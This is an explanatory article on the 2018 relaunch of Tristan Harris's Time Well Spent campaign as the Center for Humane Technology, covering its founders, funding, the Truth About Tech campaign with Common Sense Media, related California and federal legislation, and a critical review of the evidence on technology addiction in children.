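# The 2018 relaunch of Time Well Spent as the Center for Humane Technology

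## What was Time Well Spent, and what changed in February 2018?

The Center for Humane Technology (the Center) is a San Francisco nonprofit that presses companies and governments to change how consumer technology affects its users. It launched publicly in February 2018 as the successor to Time Well Spent, a campaign that former Google employee Tristan Harris had run for about three years. The campaign, whose name was also its slogan, advocated technology that serves what users value instead of maximising the time they spend on it. Harris founded the Center with two other technologists, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. They launched it with backing from several former Facebook insiders and in partnership with Common Sense Media (Common Sense), the US children's media advocacy group that James Steyer leads.

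### A slide deck at Google

At Stanford, Harris learned the persuasive techniques he later attacked. He took a course with the psychologist B. J. Fogg, whose Persuasive Technology Lab taught students how software can change people's behaviour. He then founded Apture, a start-up that gave readers of news sites pop-up explanations of whatever they highlighted. Google bought Apture in 2011, and Harris joined the Gmail team. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford, Harris (2017) recalled design meetings about whether the product should bounce when a user scrolled. He felt that nobody in the room was asking when email makes a real difference to anyone's life.

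In February 2013 he turned this complaint into a slide deck, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". In it he argued that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook were deciding how millions of people spend their attention, and that they ought to feel responsible for it. Harris sent the deck to about ten colleagues and half expected Google to fire him. He recalled that 150 people had it open at once the next morning, and 450 later that day. Bianca Bosker's 2016 profile of Harris in *The Atlantic*, which getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker* reproduces, put the eventual readership at more than 5,000 Google employees, including Larry Page, then the chief executive.

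An executive offered Harris a corner of a New York lab to study the ethics of design, and he gave himself the title of design ethicist. Little changed at Google as a result. Chris Messina, then a Google designer, told Bosker that there had been "a lot of head nods" before people went back to work. Harris blamed inertia, saying that teams had product schedules to keep and put fixing broken tools ahead of rethinking working ones.

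Harris developed the idea of Time Well Spent while in this job. He worked on it with James Williams, who was also at Google and later studied philosophy at Oxford, and Joe Edelman, a former chief technology officer of the travel-hosting site CouchSurfing. Edelman did much of the research behind it. Harris presented the concept at a TEDx event in Brussels in December 2014 and left Google a year later to work on it full time.

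Time Well Spent was mainly a proposal about measurement. A company that counts only minutes cannot distinguish the hours its users enjoyed from the hours they regret. Harris experimented with software that would log how long a person spent in each app every week, ask which of those hours had been worthwhile, and use the answers to rank the apps. Edelman released a similar tool for websites. Harris also wanted a certificate like the label on organic food, a "Hippocratic oath" for software designers, and products that would charge users money instead of relying on their attention. He suggested $7 a month for a version of Facebook built around its users' own lives. He also mocked up a Gmail "focus mode" that held back incoming messages until the user had finished a task.

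All of this relied on persuading designers and companies. Harris was Time Well Spent's only employee and paid for it himself. In 2016, Bosker described it as "more a label for his crusade" than a functioning body.

In 2017 he found a mass audience. That April, CBS's *60 Minutes* featured him in a segment on "brain hacking", and he spoke at the main TED conference. Business Insider's *A former Google executive reveals the tricks tech companies use* reports that one of his examples in the talk was YouTube, which gradually learns which videos a person prefers and lines up an endless stream of them. Other insiders were speaking up by then. *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (Lewis, 2017), a report for the *Guardian*, opened with Justin Rosenstein, a co-inventor of Facebook's "like" button, who had blocked Reddit on his laptop and banned himself from Snapchat, which he compared to heroin.

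### The attention economy and the slot machine

The campaign is based on two concepts. The first is the attention economy, in which companies compete for users' time and sell it to advertisers. A day has a fixed number of hours, so an extra hour on YouTube has to come from Facebook, television or sleep.

Harris explained the pressure this creates with the story of his own company, Apture. He had recruited its staff of twelve with the promise that they would help people learn, and he believed it. But publishers such as *The Economist* used the product because it kept readers on their sites for longer, so that was what Apture had to deliver. Harris took a long time to admit the gap, and did so with the help of a confidential discussion group of fellow founders. He argued that Mark Zuckerberg is in the same position on a vastly larger scale, because Facebook's share price depends on how much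 attention it captures, whatever Zuckerberg wants for the world. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions, but it does assume that companies put revenue first whenever it conflicts with good ones. Facebook disputed that. A spokesperson told Bosker that the company aimed to improve the quality of the experience, not to increase time spent, and surveyed users daily to check.

The second concept is persuasive design, meaning interface features built to change what users do. Harris's favourite example is the phone, which he compares to a slot machine.

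Messages, photos and "likes" can arrive on a phone at any moment. Most glances at the screen turn up nothing much, a few turn up something delightful, and the user cannot know in advance which it will be. Finding nothing is no reason to stop looking, because the next glance may be rewarded. Psychologists call these variable rewards, and their randomness reinforces a habit quickly and strongly. If a phone instead delivered every message in one batch at six in the evening, people would soon stop looking at it at noon. IBTimes UK's *Is social media hacking your brain* quotes Harris comparing phone checking to pulling a lever, where people "sometimes [...] get a reward".

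Other features then turn the glance into a longer session. Suppose the notification is a friend request. To answer it, the user passes the endless news feed and reaches a page that suggests more people to add. Each new request puts a red alert on someone else's phone, and that person feels socially obliged to respond. Harris's point is that these features together form a chain in which each person's checking sets off the next person's, even though no single feature is sinister on its own.

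Nir Eyal, a consultant who teaches companies to build habit-forming products, replied to Bosker that telling designers to avoid these techniques amounts to telling them not to make products fun, and that people have always panicked about new media and then adapted. By November 2017, Time Well Spent had answered on its website that no earlier medium used artificial intelligence to predict what would keep a person watching, influenced people around the clock, set the terms of their social lives, or worked from a personal profile of everything they had clicked. These are real differences from television, and they could make adapting harder this time, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

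### What Harris and his allies announced

The *New York Times* broke the news of the Center on 4 February 2018. The next day, Common Dreams (2018) summarised the report, describing a coalition of former Facebook employees and investors, along with former Google workers, who wanted to "correct a wrong". The Center's mission, quoted that week in mindbodygreen's *Why Ex-Silicon Valley Execs Are Rebelling Against Technology* (2018), was to "reverse the digital attention crisis" and realign technology with humanity's best interests. A joint statement on 5 February, Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018), announced a shared campaign on children and technology called Truth About Tech and named Harris a senior fellow at Common Sense.

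Much of the text on the Center's website had already appeared on Time Well Spent's. A copy of the older site from 26 November 2017 has the passage asking Apple, Samsung and Microsoft to redesign their devices, and The Next Web's *Tech group wants device makers to join fight against technology addiction* (2018) quoted the same passage from the Center on launch day. The older site also had the line that social media products are "part of a system designed to addict us", which Bend Bulletin's *Ex-tech employees target tech addiction* (2018) quoted from the new one. Some of the wording changed slightly, with YouTube autoplaying "the next perfect video" in the November copy and "the next video within seconds" in the version that Demme Learning quoted from the Center's site.

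The campaign's thinking had changed mainly before February 2018, between Bosker's 2016 profile and the November website. In 2016 Harris hoped that companies would offer a healthier product alongside their existing ones. A year later his campaign held that Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter would not reform by themselves, because reform would cost them money, so it looked for others to put pressure on them. Phone makers could help because they make their money from devices rather than screen time. Governments could make companies account for the harm they cause, consumers could demand better products, and employees could push from inside because the companies fear losing them. The campaign's complaint had also widened from distraction to mental health, children, social relationships and democracy. With the relaunch in February 2018, this programme gained a name, allies and a great deal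 of press coverage.

The Center's first projects were modest by comparison. One advised users on controlling their own habits. Scientific American's *Tech Dealers Now Trying to Save the Tech “Addicts” They’ve Created* mentions a recommendation for a browser extension that removes Facebook's news feed but leaves messages and groups in place. The Center also admitted on its site that it had a Facebook group of its own. Such advice fits poorly with Harris's frequent claim that self-control is a weak defence when a thousand people on the other side of the screen are paid to break it down. If he was right, a list of tips can have only a limited effect.

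The Ledger of Harms was to be a website compiling research on the damage technology does, so that people in the industry could build better products. The third project was humane design, the Center's term for design that starts from human weaknesses to protect people from them. *The Centre for Humane Technology is Fighting Tech Addiction* (Smith, 2018) quoted the Center's definition, which begins with "our most vulnerable human instincts". Humane design thus needs the same psychology as persuasive design. A designer who knows that unpredictable rewards keep people checking can schedule notifications to encourage the habit, or bundle them so that people have no reason to keep checking.

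In its first year, the Center spent most of its programme money on publicity. Its tax return for July 2017 to June 2018, available on Siviq, a website that republishes US nonprofit tax data, shows $410,287 in programme spending. Of that, $376,625 paid for what the Center called "generating a widespread cultural awakening", which meant television and press interviews, conference talks and briefings for lawmakers. The other $33,662 went to humane design, though the Center wrote only that it had "explored" the idea. Direct lobbying came to $3,912.

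### A new name or a new organisation?

Sources disagree on whether the Center was a new organisation or a renamed one. InfluenceWatch's *Center for Humane Technology* describes it as a single organisation formerly called Time Well Spent. PBS NewsHour had introduced Time Well Spent as an organisation that Harris founded, and Idealist's *Time Well Spent*, a listing on a nonprofit jobs site, describes it as a nonprofit with a street address in Oakland. The Center describes a movement that came before the organisation. According to its *Impact and Story*, Harris's presentation launched the movement, and Harris, Raskin and Fernando founded the Center in 2018. The biography in the Center's *Tristan Harris* says the movement laid the groundwork for "an independent nonprofit".

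The tax records favour the Center's version, but put its formation a year earlier. On the return that Siviq republishes, under registration number 82-3492182, the Center ticked the box for an initial return, gave 2017 as its year of formation and California as its legal home, and reported no assets at the start of the period. An older charity that had only changed its name would normally have earlier returns under the same number, but ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology*, which collects each year's filings, has none.

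Consistent with this, Time Well Spent was still telling visitors to its website in November 2017 that it was "building" a nonprofit. Axios' *Big money eyes the Big Tech debate* (2018) reported on 14 February, ten days after the launch, that Harris's group had not yet obtained nonprofit status. In the meantime Reboot, the charity behind the National Day of Unplugging, served as its fiscal sponsor, which let Reboot accept tax-deductible donations on the group's behalf. Granted AI's *Center For Humane Technology* dates the tax authority's ruling to 2018.

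Time Well Spent was a campaign that, according to the available records, never had its own tax-exempt body. Its organisers formed a corporation in 2017, which became publicly known as the Center in February 2018. The Center was legally new, but it continued the campaign's work and counted briefings for the congressional hearings of autumn 2017 among its achievements. It is unclear from the filings whether the founders first registered the corporation under the old name. If they did, people who remember the change as a renaming are also right.

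In September 2017, before the name changed, the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, made a short-term grant of $300,000 to what Axios called "what is now" the Center. By February it was helping Harris look for much more. The Center's first tax return showed revenue of $894,347, nearly all of it from donations. US charities report how much of their support comes from the portions of private gifts above 2 per cent of the total. The Center's figure was $841,410 out of $878,383, which means at most two donors gave more than 2 per cent. Revenue rose to $2.9 million in the year to June 2019 and $5.2 million the year after. InfluenceWatch names the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations among the funders.

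### Founders, staff and advisers

According to the Center's first tax return, its board consisted of Harris, Nick Allen and Ben Rattray, the founder of the petition site Change.org. Press reports from the launch tend to confuse the roles of the people involved. Science Trends' *Ex-Employees Of Facebook And Google Create Coalition To Fight Social Media Addiction*, for example, wrongly lists Roger McNamee, Sandy Parakilas, Justin Rosenstein and the former Apple communications executive Lynn Fox as board members.

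Harris was president and executive director and was paid $81,000 in the first year. Fernando, who had been a manager at the chipmaker Nvidia and had run a nonprofit that taught mindfulness in schools, looked after operations. He signed the first tax return as chief operating officer and later became executive director. Raskin, a former head of user experience at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had designed infinite scroll, the feature that loads new material as the reader nears the end of a page. He first appears in the filings that ProPublica collects in the year to June 2024, as a programme adviser paid $210,346. The filings list only directors, officers and the best-paid employees, so he may well have worked for the Center earlier, unpaid or for less.

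McNamee was the best-known name after Harris. He was a veteran technology investor who had put money into Facebook early and advised Zuckerberg in the company's first years. In October 2016, shortly before the US presidential election, he wrote privately to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, to share his fears about how people were misusing the platform. Their answers did not satisfy him, and in the spring of 2017 he began working with Harris. Common Sense Media presented the two as the leaders of the new Center, and The Next Web called McNamee a founding member. The Center's own *Team and Board* lists him as "Founding Advisor", which matches the filings, none of which name him as a director or employee. He kept contributing, and Harris's written testimony for a US Senate committee, *Persuasive Technology & Optimizing for Engagement*, thanks him for his help.

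Parakilas, already an ally of the Center, joined its staff. As a platform operations manager at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, he had dealt with the outside developers whose apps drew on users' data. That experience became relevant in March 2018, when the press revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through such an app. Within days, Parakilas told a UK parliamentary committee that Facebook had little idea what developers did with data once it had left the company's servers, and that in his time it had done little to find out. His complaint was about privacy and enforcement, and it gave the Center a witness on a scandal that its theory of attention did not really cover. ProPublica lists him as chief strategy officer in the year to June 2019, paid $102,879. Apple hired him in January 2019 to work on privacy, so the Center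 lost one of its few senior staff to a company it had singled out as a possible ally.

Rosenstein only advised. He had supported Harris since at least 2016 and had a company of his own to run, the work-management firm Asana.

Williams and Edelman, the other two originators of Time Well Spent, did not become founders of the Center. The Center credits both as co-founders of Time Well Spent but lists them among its many "founding allies" and advisers, who also include the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Neither man appears in the tax filings. Williams stayed in philosophy and published *Stand Out of Our Light*, a book on attention and freedom, in 2018. Edelman kept teaching his own methods for designing software around what people value, which was the original point of the slogan.

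## What did the Truth About Tech campaign promise, and what came of it?

The Center made its public debut with Truth About Tech, a joint campaign with Common Sense. Common Sense had an audience, money and lobbyists. It claimed more than 80 million users for its advice on children's media, tens of thousands of schools taught its lessons, and its advocacy arm, Common Sense Kids Action, worked on legislation. The Center had a handful of staff and far less reach, but it offered people who had worked at Google and Facebook and could describe with some authority how such companies hold attention.

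The launch statement from Common Sense Media reflects this split. The campaign would inform parents, as Common Sense already did, and enlist designers and technologists from across the industry, which a children's charity could hardly do alone. Harris, who had a role in both organisations, used the statement to appeal to his former colleagues, saying that plenty of engineers want to build apps that inform people quickly "instead of just sucking us in for as long as possible".

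### Money and airtime

The *New York Times* article that broke the story put Common Sense's contribution at $7 million, to which the Center would add capital it raised itself. Common Sense also had $50 million in donated media and airtime from partners including the cable company Comcast and the satellite broadcaster DirecTV. The plans included an advertising campaign at 55,000 US public schools. (A blog post, pbokelly's *Early Facebook and Google Employees Form Coalition to Fight What They Built* (2018), quotes the passage in full.)

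Other outlets described the funding a little differently. Herold (2018), in *New Campaign to Pressure Silicon Valley on ‘Tech Addiction’ and Kids*, wrote that the money came "primarily" from Common Sense. Axios' *Backlash builds against Big Tech for targeting kids* describes Common Sense as raising the $7 million, which could include money from outside donors, and adds that the airtime would also support the group's other work on digital well-being. Marketing Dive reported that Common Sense was "donating" the airtime, which appears to be a mistake, since in the other accounts the broadcasters gave it to Common Sense.

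The $50 million was the value of advertising slots, some of which Common Sense meant to use for other projects, so adding the figures together to get a $57 million campaign would be a mistake. The Center's share can't have been large at first, given how little it raised in its first year.

Unnamed sources also told Axios that the campaign's "anti-tech push" was frustrating key advisers of Common Sense, and that people in the technology industry felt alienated by a discussion in which they weren't represented. Axios itself drew attention to the donors. One of them, DirecTV, belonged to AT&T, and the telecom industry had recently become an enemy of the technology companies and had benefited from deregulation under the Trump administration.

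The point about the donors has some force, because Comcast and DirecTV sell television and compete with YouTube and Facebook for people's attention. They were giving airtime to a campaign that told parents to worry about their rivals. The campaign could still be right, but some of its publicity came from firms that stood to gain if people believed the warnings.

### The conference in Washington

The partners held their opening conference, "How Tech Has Kids Hooked", in Washington on 7 February 2018. The agenda in Benton Institute's *Truth About Tech* supports the complaint about the guest list, because it includes former insiders but no current employee of a technology company. Harris and Steyer spoke first, and Mike McCurry, Bill Clinton's former press secretary, moderated. Chelsea Clinton then chaired a panel on children's brains with the paediatrician Jenny Radesky and the endocrinologist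 Robert Lustig, who disagreed over whether "addiction" was the right word.

Senators Ed Markey and Mark Warner and Representative John Delaney, all Democrats, followed. McNamee discussed policy with Julián Castro, the former housing secretary, and Franklin Foer, a journalist who had written a book against the big technology companies. Fernando appeared in the last session, on solutions for families and schools.

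In an alarming speech reported by Abamu (2018) in *Relying on Big Tech in Schools Is a 'Race to the Bottom'*, Harris described supercomputers playing chess against people's minds to extract their attention. He said companies end up pointing these supercomputers at children because the share price has to keep rising. He warned that it was "game over unless we change course". Steyer called the situation an arms race for attention.

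In an interview on the day, Harris gave a calmer reason for starting with children. He said they are the most vulnerable users and often have no choice. A teacher who hears that pupils are on Facebook may set work there, and then every pupil has to use it. Harris thought such teachers were "racing to the bottom", because Facebook profits from frequent interruptions and schoolwork needs concentration. He compared social media to the food industry before Whole Foods, when manufacturers competed on price and nobody had built a business on quality. The argument about choice is probably his best one for putting children first, because it holds whether or not heavy use counts as an addiction.

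The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (CCFC) also used the conference to campaign against Messenger Kids, Facebook's chat app for children as young as five. In January it had sent Zuckerberg a letter, signed by more than 100 experts and advocates, asking Facebook to withdraw the app. According to CCFC's *February 2018 Newsletter* (2018), this demand was "a central topic of discussion" at the conference.

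Harris and Steyer also presented *A Road Map for Kids' Digital Well-Being*, which listed the techniques companies use to hold children's attention, the harms that might result and some remedies. The harms ranged from lost productivity and loneliness to attention disorders and suicidal thoughts. Common Sense had written fairly cautiously of "potentially harmful impacts" in its launch statement, but the Road Map used blunter language. Herold quotes it on the "human costs" of technology and on social media platforms "eroding teens' self-worth". The partners had promised the document on Monday and released it on Wednesday.

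### Schools, research and design standards

According to Abamu, the 55,000 schools were already using Common Sense's curriculum. Common Sense planned an awareness campaign for parents, teachers and pupils at these schools, and an upgrade of its lessons on digital citizenship. The new material would cover hate speech, fake news and a healthy balance of media use. Lessons for grades 3 to 5 (roughly ages eight to eleven) would come out that autumn, and lessons for the other grades would follow. Linda Burch, the chief strategy officer, wanted classes to work out for themselves when a message from a friend needs an answer, so that nobody felt left out for replying late.

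The school programme has lasted. The menu on Common Sense Education's *Cookie List* page lists a digital citizenship curriculum for all grades and a newer one on "Digital Literacy & Well-Being" for children up to grade 8. Common Sense Media's *Ultimate Guides* lists 92,122 member schools and 1.4 million member educators. But Common Sense was in tens of thousands of schools before it began working with the Center, so the campaign accounts for at most some of the content. It is unclear how much of the planned advertising reached the schools.

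Common Sense also promised new research on how many young people were addicted to technology and how the addiction affected them in the short and long term. It continued to publish research, as it had since 2011. Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Cinches a Late-Game Victory for Kids* (2023) looks back on this work and highlights a report on social media and mental health during the pandemic and another on body image. Those subjects are related, but neither report, as described there, measures addiction. It is uncertain whether the promised study ever appeared.

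The Standards of Ethical Design are even harder to trace. Common Sense, the Center and "a consortium of concerned technologists" were to write them for the industry to prevent and discourage addiction. This promise depended most on the Center, since it called for people who knew how designers work. It was also the closest to Time Well Spent's original idea of a certificate for good products. Kidscreen's *Common Sense, tech insiders unite against digital addictions* (2018) repeated the promise on launch day, but there is no clear sign that the partners agreed on a text or that any company adopted one.

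A year later, the discussion had turned to compulsory design rules. Common Sense held a second Truth About Tech conference in April 2019, this time with Georgetown University, where Markey announced the Kids Internet Design and Safety Act. Common Sense Media's *Senator Ed Markey to Announce Legislation on Children's Media* lists the bill's aims, which include rules for algorithms that push extreme content at children, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. The agenda in Common Sense Media's *Truth About Tech* (2019) includes sessions on privacy enforcement and on breaking up monopolies. McNamee spoke on monopolies, but neither Harris nor Fernando was on the programme. At the start of 2023, Common Sense Media was still disappointed that Congress had not made companies more accountable for how they design their platforms.

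### Two bills in California

The campaign's quickest legislative success, California's Senate Bill 1001, had little to do with addiction. The bill, by state senator Bob Hertzberg, dealt with bots, the automated accounts that pass for people on social media. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1001* (2018) dates its introduction to 5 February 2018, the same day as the launch statement, so the campaign's publicity cannot have prompted it, though Common Sense itself may well have. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), names Common Sense Kids Action as the bill's "source", the term Californian legislators use for an organisation that brings them a proposal. It lists no other known supporters, and eight business groups opposed, including the state Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association.

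Common Sense Media presented the bill as child protection. In *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018), it argued that bots had attacked students who survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and had encouraged children to use electronic cigarettes. It also sent parents to testify. Steyer made a broader case as well, calling it "basically a transparency in democracy bill" in Capital Public Radio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature, But Not Without Opposition* (2018).

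The March 2018 version of the bill required any site with at least 50 million monthly US visitors to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours, and send the state's attorney general regular accounts of what it had done. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that a bot's output is often a person's speech passed through a program, and that the rule would discourage uses "ranging from poetry to political speech". By June, Hertzberg had narrowed the bill and removed some of the reporting requirements. In *SB 1001* (2018), a letter of 30 August, the consumer advocacy group Consumers Union praised the senator's foresight but opposed the bill.

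The Assembly passed the bill that day by 64 votes to 14, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day by 32 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018). It became law on 28 September and took effect on 1 July 2019.

By then the duties on platforms had been dropped. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019) notes that the law places no duty on the service providers of online platforms. NewsLab, reposting an article from *WIRED*, described the platform as "off the hook". The law applies to whoever runs the bot, and that person can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. Without that disclosure, they break the law only if they intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message, and with the aim of promoting a sale or influencing a vote.

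The law leaves out much of what Common Sense had complained about. It could cover a disguised bot that sells electronic cigarettes, but not one that harasses a Parkland student, unless that bot is also selling something or canvassing for votes.

In 2025 a California legislator tried to extend the rule to any bot that could pass for a human, since generative AI had made such bots common. In its analysis, *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed an express enforcement mechanism, which the 2018 law lacked. The Assembly passed the new bill 77 to 2, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a committee shelved it that August.

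Common Sense deserves much of the credit for the 2018 law and some of the responsibility for how little it covers. The Center's role is less clear. Marketing Dive listed the bots bill among the Center's first lobbying efforts, but the Center spent almost nothing on direct lobbying in its first year.

The second Californian bill was much closer to the campaign's subject, and it failed. Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Sponsors New Legislation to Study Impact of Social Media* (2018) announced the California Digital Health Research Act on 8 March 2018 and described it as part of Truth About Tech. The bill's author was Ed Chau, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee. The act, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2662* (2018), would have provided for pilot projects, a grant programme, a panel of experts to review the research on children and electronic media, and a report to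 legislators by the end of 2022.

Chau seems to have anticipated doubts about both the science and the cost. An amendment changed "digital addiction" in one of the bill's findings to "possible digital addictions". The programme's $5 million was to come entirely from private donors, and the state could spend nothing on it until they had given the full sum. Even so, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee set the bill aside on 25 May 2018, and it went no further.

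### Markey's research bill

Congress eventually passed a bill of the same kind. When the campaign launched, Markey was drafting legislation for a federal study of how electronic media affect children's development. He introduced it on 26 July 2018 as the Children and Media Research Advancement Act (CAMRA). *Bill would commission research on children's technology use* (2018), from Markey's office, lists three Republicans among its Senate sponsors. Delaney, who had also spoken at the February conference, introduced it in the House with a Republican colleague. The government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), would run the programme. Quartz's *A bipartisan group has introduced a bill* puts the cost at $95 million and notes that Steyer had advised on the bill.

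Some of the companies that the campaign was attacking also endorsed the bill. Office of Senator Collins' *Senator Collins Joins Bipartisan Group Introducing Legislation* lists Facebook and the Internet Association as endorsers, alongside Common Sense and the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood. The bill funded studies and did not require Facebook to change its product, and a company that disputes the evidence against it loses little by asking for more. By contrast, the Internet Association had opposed the bots bill in the spring, when that bill still put duties on platforms.

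The bill moved slowly despite wide support. The first version died in committee, as LegiScan's *US SB3286* (2018) shows, and Markey reintroduced it in February 2019 and in 2021. In December 2022 congressional leaders included it in the large spending package for the following year, with $15 million for the first year of research. They left out the new privacy rules for children and teenagers that Markey had wanted alongside it. In *Senator Markey Celebrates Inclusion of CAMRA Act* (Office of Senator Markey, 2022), he welcomed the research but said that Congress had "failed a moral test" on privacy. The package became law on 29 December.

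The federal research bill that the partners backed at the launch passed almost five years later. Truth About Tech played only a modest part in that. Common Sense Media says it began pressing for such a programme more than a decade before the bill passed, well before the Center existed. It thanks a coalition of groups and companies, and attributes the victory partly to public concern that had grown over the previous year. The 2018 campaign gave Markey a platform and some publicity while he was writing the bill, but Common Sense's persistence over several Congresses probably mattered more.

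The research itself has been slow to follow. In April 2024 the NIH held a two-day workshop in response to the act, and its mental health institute published a summary (NIMH, 2024). The NIH later set out its priorities in a research agenda from its child health institute, *Addressing the Impacts of Technology and Digital Media* (NICHD, 2024). In June 2025 it gave advance notice of a $3 million call for research proposals on children and digital media. When it last updated its *Notice of Intent to Publish a Funding Opportunity Announcement*, on 13 May 2026, it was still not accepting applications and expected to make the awards in April 2027. The NIH may have funded other research on the subject.

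## How strong was the evidence that technology was addicting and harming children?

In its launch statement, Common Sense Media backed its warnings with figures from three sources. A 2015 Common Sense survey found that teenagers used an average of nine hours of media a day and "tweens" (children aged 8 to 12) used six. A 2016 Common Sense poll found that half of teenagers felt addicted to their mobile devices. Common Sense also cited Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University and the author of *iGen*, a book about the generation that grew up with smartphones. It credited her with finding that eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) who were heavy users were 56 per cent more likely to say they were unhappy, 27 per cent more likely to be depressed and 35 per cent more likely to have a risk factor for suicide.

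These figures come from real surveys, some very large. But none of the surveys diagnosed addiction or could show that technology had caused the harm.

### Nine hours a day

The survey behind the first claim, Common Sense Media's *The Common Sense Census* (2015), had a good sample: 2,658 people aged 8 to 18, from a panel that represented the whole country. They estimated how long they had spent on each activity the day before, and the researchers added up the answers. (Among the funders was John Delaney, the congressman who later spoke at the campaign's conference.)

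The problem with the total is that it included television, music, books and newspapers as well as phones and games, and counted simultaneous activities separately. A teenager who read a paperback for an hour with the radio on added two hours. Doran (2015), in *Media Usage Highest Among Poor, Minority Youth, Report Finds*, pointed out that without music and print the averages fell to 6 hours 40 minutes for teenagers and 4 hours 36 minutes for tweens. Even those figures include television and count two screens at once as double time. The survey also left out time spent texting, which people in the pilot tests could not estimate, and this made the total too low.

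Social media, the campaign's main target, took up much less of the day. Common Sense Media's *Landmark Report* (2015) gives averages of 1 hour 32 minutes for teenage girls and 52 minutes for boys. The launch statement wasn't wrong to say that teenagers "use" nine hours of media, but the same sentence added that "the amount of tech in their lives has negative effects", as if all nine hours were spent on the kind of technology Harris was attacking.

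### Is "addiction" a diagnosis?

The claim about addiction comes from a telephone poll of 620 parents and 620 of their children, aged 12 to 18. All of them already used a mobile device. Half the teenagers said they felt addicted to theirs, and 59 per cent of the parents thought their children were. In the same poll, 85 per cent of parents said their teenager's device use had either made no difference to their relationship or helped it.

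Felt and Robb (2016) published these results for Common Sense in *Technology Addiction*, along with a review of more than 180 articles, books and interviews. The review was much more cautious than the launch statement. One earlier survey of the research on American adolescents and college students had found estimates of internet addiction ranging from 0 to 26 per cent, which suggests that researchers weren't all measuring the same thing. Researchers also disagreed about whether internet addiction was a new disorder or a symptom of an existing one, and much of the research was on college students and adults. Less than two years before his organisation announced its planned study of "digital addiction", Steyer wrote in the foreword that people might be "too quick to label as 'addiction'" what was really a normal adaptation to changing social norms.

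At the time of the relaunch, psychiatrists had not agreed on whether technology was addictive. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual had no entry for technology addiction, and listed "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition that needed more research. The World Health Organization has since recognised a gaming disorder, but that diagnosis doesn't cover social media or phones in general.

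At the February 2018 conference, the endocrinologist Robert Lustig argued that dopamine neurons die when they are overstimulated. Part of his reasoning is well established. Dopamine carries signals about reward, and when a drug repeatedly floods the brain with it, the receiving cells reduce their number of receptors, so the person needs more of the drug for the same effect. Cell damage is a much stronger claim. Researchers have found it in animals given high doses of methamphetamine, which raises dopamine far above the levels that ordinary rewards produce. Nobody has shown that notifications or "likes" kill neurons in children. Felt and Robb reported evidence that the brains of people with gaming disorder resemble those of substance users and pathological gamblers, but a resemblance on a scan could have existed before the gaming began, and it doesn't show that cells are dying.

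David Kleeman, an executive at Dubit, a research consultancy and digital studio for children's media, attended the conference and objected to its language the next day. In *Why ethical kids media needs more than Common Sense*, Kleeman (2018) noted that Lustig's account of behavioural addiction was his own assessment and "not a psychiatric standard". Other speakers seemed to use the word as casually as children do, and one called Doritos addictive. Kleeman thought an organisation that promotes itself as a source of unbiased advice had a duty to be more precise, because the press would put the word in headlines and frighten parents.

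Kleeman also complained that no speaker dealt with what children need at particular ages, and Harris admitted to him that the Center's technologists didn't know children. He also objected that Common Sense had recently approved Messenger Kids for ages 10 and up, then signed CCFC's letter against it, although the app had not changed. Although Kleeman works in the industry, he took the Center's concerns seriously. He thought the partnership could produce better design, with the Center supplying the technical knowledge and Common Sense the knowledge of families.

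The evidence available in 2018 supported the word "addiction" only as a figure of speech for most of the behaviour that the Truth About Tech campaign described. Teenagers can reasonably use the word that way about their phones, but it is less reasonable in a campaign that presented itself as telling the truth about technology.

### Twenge's three percentages

Twenge's figures reached the public in an article for *The Atlantic*, *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* (Twenge, 2017). The first two come from Monitoring the Future, a national survey of school pupils. The 56 per cent figure compares eighth-graders who spent ten or more hours a week on social media with those who spent less. The 27 per cent figure is also for eighth-graders who used social media heavily.

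The 35 per cent figure describes teenagers who spent three or more hours a day on electronic devices. The launch statement attributed it to eighth-graders, but the data on suicide risk come from the Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance System, a government survey of pupils in grades 9 to 12.

The academic version of the research, *Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates Among U.S. Adolescents* (Twenge, Joiner and colleagues, 2017), used answers from 506,820 pupils and explains the measures. Pupils counted as high in depressive symptoms if their average score across six statements, such as "Life often seems meaningless", was at or above the midpoint. This was not a clinical diagnosis. Pupils counted as having a suicide-related outcome if they said yes to any of four questions, the mildest of which asked about two weeks of sadness or hopelessness that had stopped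 some of their usual activities. In 2015 about 36 per cent of all the pupils had at least one such outcome, so having "a risk factor for suicide" was much more common than the phrase suggests.

In this paper, pupils who used devices for three or more hours a day were 34 per cent more likely to have a suicide-related outcome than those who used them less. Daily users of social media were 13 per cent more likely to have high depressive symptoms than less frequent users. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is about 1.4 per cent for device use and suicide-related outcomes and about 0.25 per cent for social media use and depressive symptoms.

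Both sets of numbers can be right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are heavy users. Of these, 30 are unhappy (15 per cent), as are 80 of the other 800 (10 per cent). The heavy users are 50 per cent more likely to be unhappy, yet 170 of them are not unhappy, and most of the unhappy teenagers are not heavy users. The correlation between heavy use and unhappiness is about 0.064, so heavy use accounts for only 0.4 per cent of the variation in unhappiness.

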